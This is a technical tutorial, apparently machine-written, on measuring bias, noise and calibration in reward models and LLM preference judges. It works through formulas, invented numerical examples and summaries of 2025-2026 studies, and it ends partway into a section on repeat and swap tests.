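# How to detect systematically biased reward models and preference judges

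## What a biased evaluator is and how bias differs from noise

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. A preference judge is a general-purpose language model that has not had this training and is instead instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. Developers use both in place of human evaluation, which is slow and expensive. The word *evaluator* covers reward models, preference judges and human annotators.

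Developers use reward models throughout post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. They rank sampled responses by score and keep the best as new training data, or they run reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards responses that score well. They also use reward models without further training in best-of-n selection, where the system samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Teams use preference judges to make product decisions too. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a team can release a change because its judge scores improved, without first testing it on users.

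### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a score $r$, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the responses people chose more likely to win. For a pair with a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $d$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_d)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, because only the difference between scores matters.

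The Bradley-Terry model accounts for random inconsistency in annotators' choices, but not for consistent bias. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model by assuming that the score difference between two answers varies randomly around their true difference in quality, following a logistic distribution with a scale of one. If annotators tend to choose long answers whatever their content, training raises the scores of long answers, and nothing in the loss separates that bias from quality.

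### Why averaging removes one error and not the other

Suppose that a response has a true quality $q$. What counts as quality depends on the standard, meaning the property that the evaluator should track, such as correctness or the considered preference of a named group. For now take $q$ as given. One reading from an evaluator is then

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is bias, which is error that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. Noise, $\varepsilon$, is error that varies between repeated judgements, with mean zero and variance $v$.

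Now average $n$ independent readings of the same response. The error of the average is $b + \bar{\varepsilon}$, where $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the mean of the $n$ noise terms. Its expected square is $b^2 + 2b\,E[\bar{\varepsilon}] + E[\bar{\varepsilon}^2]$. The middle term vanishes because noise averages to zero. The last one equals $v/n$, since the mean of $n$ independent readings has one $n$th of the variance of a single reading. Hence

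$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

More readings shrink $v/n$ towards zero and leave $b^2$ alone.

Suppose two invented judges score answers on a ten-point scale. Judge N has no bias, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Judge B's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but it overrates long answers by 0.6 points on average. The table gives each judge's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) on a long answer.

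| Readings averaged | Judge N | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

On a single reading, judge B is much closer to the truth. The two judges' mean squared errors are equal at six readings, where $2.25/n = 0.36 + 0.09/n$. With more readings, judge N's average keeps getting closer to the truth, while judge B's stays about 0.6 away.

Judge B looks even worse when the task is to choose between answers. Suppose a short answer is truly 0.3 points better than a long one, and the noise is normally distributed. With one reading of each answer, judge N picks the short one 56% of the time and judge B only 24% of the time, even though judge B had the smaller error on the long answer. Averaging 25 readings of each answer raises judge N's success rate to 76%, but lowers judge B's to about 1 in 5,000.

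Real judges behave similarly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, and eleven of them mark 1,400 English essays. One or two calls were enough to make a judge's scores reproducible, but a second trained human marker was still more accurate on three of the four English essay sets. Sunkavalli's explanation is that repeating the calls makes a score more precise but leaves it biased.

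*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measures both bias and noise by splitting the variance of a benchmark score into parts due to the questions, the randomness of the answers, the choice of judge and a residual. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, the variance between questions was 0.393 squared points, which averaging over all 80 reduces to about 0.005. The variance from the choice of judge was 0.427, and with a single judge it stays at 0.427 however many questions there are. The paper measures each judge's offset from the average of a five-judge panel, not from the truth, so the judge variance excludes any bias that all five share.

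An evaluator can also have no visible noise. A reward model gives essentially the same score each time it scores the same text, and developers often set a judge's sampling temperature to zero so that its ratings vary less. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the bias $b$. Such evaluators also still make patternless errors that differ from one response to the next. These errors average out over many responses, but rescoring a single response doesn't reveal them.

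Bias is defined relative to a condition, such as answer length. A judge that overrates long answers by 0.6 and underrates short ones by 0.6 has an average error of zero on a set with equal numbers of each, so someone who checked only the overall average would miss the bias.

### Offset, compression and errors tied to a feature

The simplest bias is a constant offset, where the evaluator marks everything too high or too low by the same amount. The offset cancels when two outputs are compared, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but it matters a great deal when scores are held to a pass mark. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen almost no sign of the difference in severity. In the worst case, correcting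 the scores against a sample of human-marked essays cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

For the bias to cancel, the same judge must also score both sides of the comparison. Sunkavalli found that replacing a judge with another version could shift its marks by up to 133 points. If a school changed judges between last year's essays and this year's, it could see marks fall even if the essays were equally good.

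An evaluator can also compress or stretch the scale. A judge that compresses scores weak responses too high and strong ones too low. The slope of the judge's marks against human labels measures this, and a slope of one preserves differences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports slopes from 0.14 to 0.54 on the ELLIPSE corpus of student essays, depending on the trait. At 0.14, a one-level difference in the label moves the judge's mark by about a seventh of a level. Some of that shortfall comes from random error in the labels, which also flattens the slope. One human rater's marks against another's gave slopes of only 0.44 to 0.54. But the judges were compared with a label built from two raters, which is less noisy than either rater's marks, so comparing their slopes with the human ones understates how much the judges compress.

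Compression keeps responses in order, so without noise it doesn't change their ranking. With noise, it makes ranking more expensive because more readings are needed. If compression halves the distance between two responses and the noise stays the same, telling them apart takes four times as many readings.

For pass/fail judges, the effect follows from two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. If the true share of good responses is $\theta$, the judge reports on average $0.9\theta + 0.3(1-\theta)$, or $0.3 + 0.6\theta$. The 0.3 is an offset, and the 0.6 compresses differences between systems, so a real gain of ten points shows up as six. On average, a system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores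 84%. The reported and true figures agree only at 75%.

An error tied to a feature of the response, such as its length, does more harm because it changes which response wins. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split the pairs in a reward-model benchmark by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX picked the preferred answer in 95.14% of pairs where it was longer and 77.93% where it was shorter. A difference in difficulty between the two groups does not alone explain this gap, because a smaller reward model, GRM, scored about the same on both (89.94% and 89.34%).

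Schultzberg shows how a judge's errors can affect a release decision. In the example, a judge passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both the old and new versions of a product, a true gain of 2.0 percentage points shows up as 1.7, which is too small but has the right sign. But if 65% of the new version's outputs are good and the judge passes those 3 percentage points less often, the new version's measured pass rate falls by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The measured effect is then −0.25 points, so the improvement looks like a loss. Adding test cases would narrow the error bars but would not correct this bias.

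An evaluator can be biased by who wrote the response. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last of five models by the panel's average but tied for first when it judged itself. Three different models ranked first depending on which of the five was the judge.

Stronger judges are less biased, but some bias remains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured verbosity bias by padding answers with an innocuous fixed string. The measured bias fell from 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B to roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

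### Calibration

An evaluator is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it.

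The logistic function can convert the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses into a confidence that the higher-scored one is better. In *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on real user interactions, confidence computed this way differed from accuracy by less than 3% on average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) similarly compares eight preference judges with human choices. Seven had a calibration error of 0.06 or less. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, matched the human choice about ten percentage points less often than its score gaps implied. Good calibration on one dataset may not carry over to another. On a different collection of conversations, both Qwen judges in the study fell outside the well-calibrated range.

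A judge can be well calibrated and still be useless. For example, if a set of pairs is shuffled so that the better answer comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first answer with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. But its verdicts carry no information about which answer is better.

Conversely, multiplying all of a well-calibrated reward model's scores by three makes it badly overconfident without changing any rankings. A score gap that used to give the higher-scoring response a 73% predicted chance of being preferred now gives it 95%.

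Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found this separation in real data. They tested 17 ways of mapping judge scores onto human ratings, with four judges and five datasets. Fourteen of the methods were a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. A mapping that never decreases must leave this correlation unchanged because it cannot reorder the scores. Such a correction can repair an offset or a compressed scale but not a preference for length, because its only input is the score.

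An overall calibration figure can also hide a judge's preference for longer answers. Suppose a judge reports 85% confidence in every verdict and picks the shorter answer as often as the longer one. It is right 95% of the time when it picks the shorter answer and 75% of the time when it picks the longer one. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is ten points underconfident when it picks the shorter answer and ten points overconfident when it picks the longer one.

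### Cohen's kappa

Studies of judges often report agreement with human labels, and raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their own pass rates but gave verdicts independently.

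Suppose a human and a judge each pass 80 of 100 responses. They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails, so $p_o = 0.80$. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of responses and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, so the agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests. A judge that passed every response would also agree with this human 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

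Kappa does not separate bias from noise, though. In the example, ten of the 20 disagreements run in each direction. A judge that instead failed 20 of the human's 80 passes and agreed on everything else would still have 80% agreement, but all its errors would run in the same direction, and its kappa would be higher, at 0.55.

### The order of the tests

The tests start with the standard and the labels that represent it, since every later result depends on them. The next tests use repeated, reordered and identical inputs to measure noise and position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Later tests check a judge's errors against reference labels, change one feature of a response, search for biases that nobody has listed, or work without labels. The final tests examine what a reward model selects and trains, where picking the highest scores can enlarge a bias.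 The last step is to decide what to do with an evaluator that fails.

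## Choosing the standard and checking the labels that represent it

An evaluator can only be biased relative to a standard. For example, a judge that favours responses which refuse the user's request is biased if the standard is what visitors to LMArena vote for, but may be correct if the standard is safety. LMArena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that a refusal lowers a response's predicted win rate there by 31 percentage points. In the safety subset of RewardBench 2, however, refusing is often the right answer. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes, it picked the right answer on 8.9% of those safety items, compared with the 25% that guessing would give.

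A usable standard specifies a quality, the people whose judgement counts and the conditions under which they judge. "The answer a practising pharmacist would give a patient after looking up the doses" covers all three, while "helpfulness" covers only the quality. The answer a patient would choose after ten seconds of reading is a different standard, and a judge that rewards a reassuring tone might meet this standard but not the pharmacist's.

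Writing the standard into a judge's prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers to difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. When they regressed the overall verdict on the five criterion scores, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. A rubric is therefore poor evidence of what a judge measures, though some of the unexplained variance is presumably noise, so the result doesn't prove that the judges followed a hidden standard.

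### Three sources of labels

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Low per item once a key or test program exists | Mathematics, code, factual questions | Wrong keys, and checkers that reward form |
| Expert panels | High, since each label takes skilled time | Specialist questions, in small samples | Too few labels, and errors that outsiders can't spot |
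| Crowd preferences | Low per vote | Almost any prompt | Voters reward what is easy to see, or are the wrong group |

Auditors keep finding errors in the answer keys of benchmarks with checkable answers, even though these look like the safest standard. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists audits of the knowledge test MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and a benchmark for writing database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark builders also copy errors from older datasets. For example, mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

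Wrong labels matter more as evaluators improve, because they account for a larger share of an evaluator's apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to review 598 images from the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet-Hard. Among the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of errors were on images that both judges flagged as mislabelled.

Experts can label answers that no program can check, but few people are qualified to check those labels. Land and Bikel treated every label in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written questions, as correct when they scored their method, because deciding whether a label is right takes expertise in the field. Trained people also disagree with each other. On the ELLIPSE essays, one human rater's scores only weakly predicted another's.

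Crowd votes have the broadest coverage, but different crowds prefer different things. Movva and colleagues compared seven preference datasets and found that the same feature could make a response more likely to be chosen in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes, for example, help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant replies. A team that pools such datasets mixes several standards, and no evaluator can match all of them.

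When the standard is correctness, it makes sense to use checkable answers and have experts reread a sample. Crowd votes are sensible when the voters are the product's intended users, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because most voters lack the time and knowledge to judge it.

### Is a liking for length or formatting an error?

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat length, formatting and a confident tone as superficial. They argue that a response can gain reward from these attributes without being any more correct, and that training then produces more of them. They tested five reward models on pairs from Arena votes in which style and the voters' preference conflict. Four of the models agreed with the voters on 20% to 36% of pairs, and the fifth on 51%. Editing one of the models to depend less on such attributes raised its agreement from 20% to 56%.

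These low scores show that the models rely on style, but not that they rely on it more than voters do. A reward model that had perfectly learned the voters' average taste for style would also do badly on these pairs, which were picked because the vote went against style.

Style arguably counts as part of quality because people seem to want it. With length held constant, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raised the win rate on LMArena by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of value-laden conversations, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Lists are easier to scan, and a longer answer may contain more information. Ignoring these benefits can produce bad labels. RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, pairs a deliberately concise "chosen" answer with a detailed "rejected" answer that has a flaw inserted.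 Land and Bikel found that the chosen answer's brevity can do more harm than the flaw.

Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset disagree about formatting more than about anything else Movva and colleagues measured. They estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. An evaluator that matches the majority is wrong for those annotators whenever the choice depends on layout.

The dispute is mostly about which standard to use. If the standard is correctness, any preference for length between equally correct answers is an error. If it is the considered preference of a group, the error is the difference between the evaluator's preference for length and the group's. Having some annotators read both answers in full and check the claims gives an estimate of the group's preference. For example, if quick votes favour longer answers by 15 points and careful votes favour them by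 5, then 5 points are part of the standard and the other 10 are annotator bias that a reward model trained on the quick votes would learn.

### How faulty labels mislead

Suppose an audit set has 100 pairs and ten of the labels are wrong, six because the annotators favoured the longer answer and four because of unrelated slips. A perfect judge disagrees with all ten wrong labels, so it agrees with 90% of the labels. A judge that shares the six length errors and makes no others disagrees with only four labels, so it agrees with 96%.

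| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with labels | Agreement once the four slips are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Shares the six length errors | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Makes six errors on correctly labelled pairs | 94% | 84% | 88% |

The two imperfect judges are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 12 points. A larger audit set with the same error rates would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Collecting more votes per pair doesn't help either, because a majority vote can remove the four random slips but not the six length errors, and the length-biased judge then gets a perfect score.

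Something similar may have happened on public benchmarks. Land and Bikel looked at preference items whose labels their method flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with those labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have been trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the response data can't distinguish these explanations.

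Label errors also damage reward models during training, even when the errors are random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a growing share of HH-RLHF pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels swapped, at which point the labels contain no information about quality.

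### Auditing preference data

The cheapest check is duplicate annotation, in which two people label the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. If each is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two annotators err independently and at the same rate, 82% agreement implies that each is right 90% of the time. This calculation fails when they share a bias, because duplicate annotation measures only the noise in their labels and misses the errors they make together. In the invented audit set, if both annotators make the same six length errors per 100 pairs, and each makes an average of four more errors independently on the other 94, they agree on about 92% of pairs. The formula then gives an error rate of 4%, but the true rate is 10%.

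Blind relabelling can find shared errors if the new annotators are more careful or better informed than the old ones. They shouldn't see the original label, the evaluator's verdict or the names of the models, and the order of the two answers should be random. For each wrong label, the auditor records which answer it favoured and whether that answer was longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable. The sample also needs to be large enough to estimate the error rate precisely, since ten errors in 100 relabelled pairs leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17%.

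A sound sample for relabelling includes pairs on which the evaluator and the label agree. Relabelling only the pairs on which they disagree favours the evaluator. For the length-biased judge above, those pairs are exactly the four slips, so correcting them raises its score to 100% while the six errors it shares with the annotators go unexamined.

After collecting the new labels, the next step is to identify the cause of each disagreement. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures in AI systems, sorts its disagreements into detector errors, mechanical label defects such as a faulty rule, defects of interpretation, and cases where the label measures something other than the failure in question. Detector errors were the most common cause on only four of 21 benchmarks. These counts are rough because a single reader made every classification, but the categories are useful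 because each requires a different fix.

Language models make relabelling cheaper, but they can disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test split of HH-RLHF, the pairs set aside for evaluation. It flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs as suspicious and asked models from three companies to judge whether their labels were wrong. One model confirmed 191 errors. At least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

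Land and Bikel use many models' answers to decide which labels deserve a second look. They model the probability that model $m$ gives the labelled answer to item $i$ as

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty, $a_i$ how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, $c_i$ the agreement expected from a very weak model and $d_i$ the agreement expected from an arbitrarily strong one. They fit each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$. If zero fits better, stronger models are moving away from the label, which makes the label suspect. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks the method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, against 3% of unflagged items. GPT-5.4 gave those verdicts, after weighing other strong models' judgements. A bias common to strong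 models could therefore both flag a correct label and confirm the flag, so people should make the final decision.

### Regression and automated feature discovery

Regression shows which features of a response predict the labels. Movva and colleagues model the probability that an annotator prefers answer A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma x)$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two answers on some feature and $x$ is their difference in word count. Both have a standard deviation of one, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies the odds of preferring A by $e^{\beta}$. Leaving out $x$ would credit formatting with some of the effect of length, since formatted answers tend to be longer.

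A large $\beta$ alone is not evidence of bias, because the feature may correlate with real quality. An auditor can use relabelled pairs to check this by adding the careful label to the regression. If length still predicts the original label, the original annotators gave length more weight than the careful ones did.

Regression needs a list of features, and an auditor may not think of the right ones. The method of Movva and colleagues finds them automatically. It represents each answer as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, subtracts one answer's list from the other's, and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences. The autoencoder describes each difference using a few features from a larger set, here about four out of 32. A language model then puts each feature into words, and a second model checks the description against up to 300 other pairs. The regression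 then estimates the feature's effect on the labels.

The features captured about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model achieved in predicting preferences. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method that uses a language model to summarise a dataset as written principles. However, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and they warn that the features only correlate with people's choices. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. After reading the examples, they concluded that the subject was irrelevant to the prompts, not that annotators were hostile to it. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

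They also tried to repair the reward model by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal, then retraining it. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 safety items rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The reversal replaced the voters' standard with a safety standard rather than correcting mistakes, since the voters had apparently meant what they chose. A team that does the same should disclose this.

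### UNMASK's run on RewardBench 2

Benchmarks for reward models contain their own surface patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read unlabelled examples and propose patterns as short programs, such as "the response has more than 300 words". They run each program on the data and test whether the pattern is associated with the label, correcting for the number of tests. They keep a pattern if the association also holds on held-out data.

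They measure the association with an odds ratio. For a pattern associated with chosen responses, this is the odds of being chosen with the pattern divided by the odds of being chosen without it. For a pattern associated with rejected responses, they use the odds of rejection instead.

| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share of responses with the pattern that had this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
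| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, on a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |

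In the Ties subset, longer responses were again more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 2.0. In Precise IF, which tests instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

The Focus figures imply that 18% of responses over 300 words were chosen, against about 58% of shorter ones. A judge could score well on this subset by favoring short responses. A judge biased toward formatting would lose points on Focus and gain them on Factuality, and an overall score could hide both effects. Scoring a crude rule such as "pick the shortest answer" on each subset gives a baseline. If a judge barely beats the baseline, its score on that subset is weak evidence that it can recognize quality.

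The largest ratio, 161, is the least worrying because refusing is often the correct response in the safety subset, so refusals should predict the chosen answer. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because the label records praise. The value of 161 is also imprecise. If every response with the phrase was chosen, the uncorrected odds ratio would be infinite.

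The run on RewardBench 2 used no reward model, so the ratios describe the benchmark's labels. Showing that a particular evaluator relies on one of these patterns requires editing responses to remove the pattern and checking whether the evaluator's judgments change.

### Items with several defensible ratings

Some items have no single right label. Two careful people can disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and one person can find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three causes of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to pick one option when several seem reasonable. They propose asking raters for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable.

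For example, suppose 30% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 50% would accept either. Then 80% accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". If all raters must choose one label, and four-fifths of those who would accept either choose "not toxic", that label wins by 60% to 40% even though fewer raters accept it.

Over repeated calls, judge C accepts each label as often as people do, but says "toxic" whenever it is undecided. Judge D is never undecided and says "toxic" 40% of the time. On forced choices, judge D matches the human split exactly and judge C looks wrong. But judge C matches people exactly on response sets, while judge D accepts "toxic" half as often as they do. If a platform removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, judge C correctly flags this comment for removal and judge D lets it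 through.

Evaluators can score a judge on such items by collecting response sets from people and from the judge, then computing the share of each group's sets that accepts each option. The mean squared difference between the human and judge shares measures how far apart they are. In the example it is 0 for judge C and $(0.4^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.085$ for judge D. If the judge's output feeds a decision, evaluators can apply the decision's cut-off to both sets of shares and count how often the resulting decisions agree. The judge's rate of positive decisions minus the human rate gives the direction of the bias.

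Response sets take more effort to collect than forced choices, but a sample may be enough. Guerdan and colleagues show that forced choices can be converted into response sets if one knows how likely each response set is given each choice, assuming that all raters resolve their indecision in the same way. A team could estimate those probabilities by having some raters answer in both formats.

The choice of format can change which judge ranks first. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models rating toxicity, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method. A later version of their paper, published at NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports an improvement of up to 31%, according to Papernotes' summary.

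For pairwise comparisons, the simplest remedy is to let annotators mark both answers as acceptable. Pairs with no defensible winner can stay in training data, where their noise averages out over many examples, but a judge's disagreement with their labels shouldn't count as an error.

### How many labelled items a test needs

Many tests for bias compare a judge's accuracy on two groups of items, such as pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If the true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of items needed in each group is approximately

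$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70% requires $7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01$, or about 290 labelled items per group. Distinguishing 80% from 75% requires about 1,090 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

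Random label errors increase the number of items needed. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with the labels 74% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy agrees 66% of the time. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, so the test needs about 510 items per group. Testing ten features instead of one, with a correction for multiple tests, raises the original 290 items per group to about 490.

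These figures apply to each group, not to the whole audit set. If the shorter answer is better in only a fifth of pairs, a random sample needs about 1,450 pairs to include 290 of that kind. Word counts don't require labels, so the unlabelled pairs can be sorted by length difference first, and more of the likely rarer kind sent for labelling. This reduces the number of labels needed. The pairs should also be independent, because ten pairs built from the same prompt provide less information than ten from different prompts.

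## Measuring noise with repeated, reordered and identical inputs

Several tests need no reference labels because they only compare an evaluator's verdicts with each other. An auditor can submit the same input again, swap the order of the two responses, reword the instruction, or submit two copies of the same response.

### What each step isolates

Suppose a preference judge compares responses A and B. On any one call, write its lean towards A as

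$$d = \Delta + b \pm p + w + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality, and $b$ is the extra favour A gets from its features, such as greater length. The term $p$ is the judge's lean towards whichever response comes first, so it favours A when A comes first and B otherwise. The term $w$ is the effect of the instruction's wording (the word "thorough" might favour the more detailed response, for example), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The judge picks A if $d$ is clearly positive and B if it is clearly negative. If ties are allowed, the judge declares one when $d$ is close to zero.

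| Step | What changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judgement | Only $\varepsilon$ | Noise |
| Swap the responses | The sign of $p$ | Position bias, plus noise |
| Reword the instruction | $w$ | Sensitivity to wording, plus noise |
| Submit two copies of one response | $\Delta$, $b$ and $w$ become zero | Preference with no difference in content |

Repeats alone cannot reveal bias, because subtracting one repeat from another cancels everything except the noise, $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict on every repeat. Swapping the order reveals this bias, because the lean towards A changes by $2p$ when A moves from first to second.

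None of the four steps measures $b$. A judge that prefers longer responses favors the longer one in either position, and its preference has no effect on identical responses, which have the same length. Detecting this preference requires reference labels or edited responses.

Repeats should use the same temperature as the real evaluation. Response caching should be turned off, because a cache returns the stored verdict and makes any judge look perfectly consistent. After swapping the order of two responses, the auditor should record which response won rather than which position, because a judge that answers "the first one" both times has picked two different winners.

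Most reward models score responses one at a time, so there is no order to swap, and they give two copies of a response essentially the same score. The closest equivalent test is to make a small change to the text that shouldn't matter, such as adding a typing error.

### How many repeats a verdict needs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts flipped. The flip rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the tasks and reached 56% on one.

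*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports how often a majority vote over fewer calls matches the majority over all 50. A single call matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three calls, and 95% took eleven. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, 90% agreement took 15 calls. For the hardest questions, even 50 calls were too few to reach 95%.

A few questions need many calls because a majority vote becomes reliable slowly when the judge is nearly split. Under the binomial distribution, if a judge picks its usual winner on 90% of calls, a majority of three picks that winner 97% of the time. If it does so on only 60% of calls, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. Reaching 95% would take about 65 calls. For a pair that close, reporting the split is more useful than making more calls.

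These percentages compare the judge with its own majority, which may be wrong.

Single scores also vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that a judge's repeated ratings can be almost arbitrary in the worst case. Keeping only one run hides this variation, a problem that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call "fixed randomness". For example, if a judge misses a critical weakness in a medical model by chance on the one run a team keeps, the team will mistake that error for the judge's consistent assessment.

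### Repeat and swap tests on 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert human verdicts, 350 items from JudgeBench with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench judgements three to five times, in both orders.

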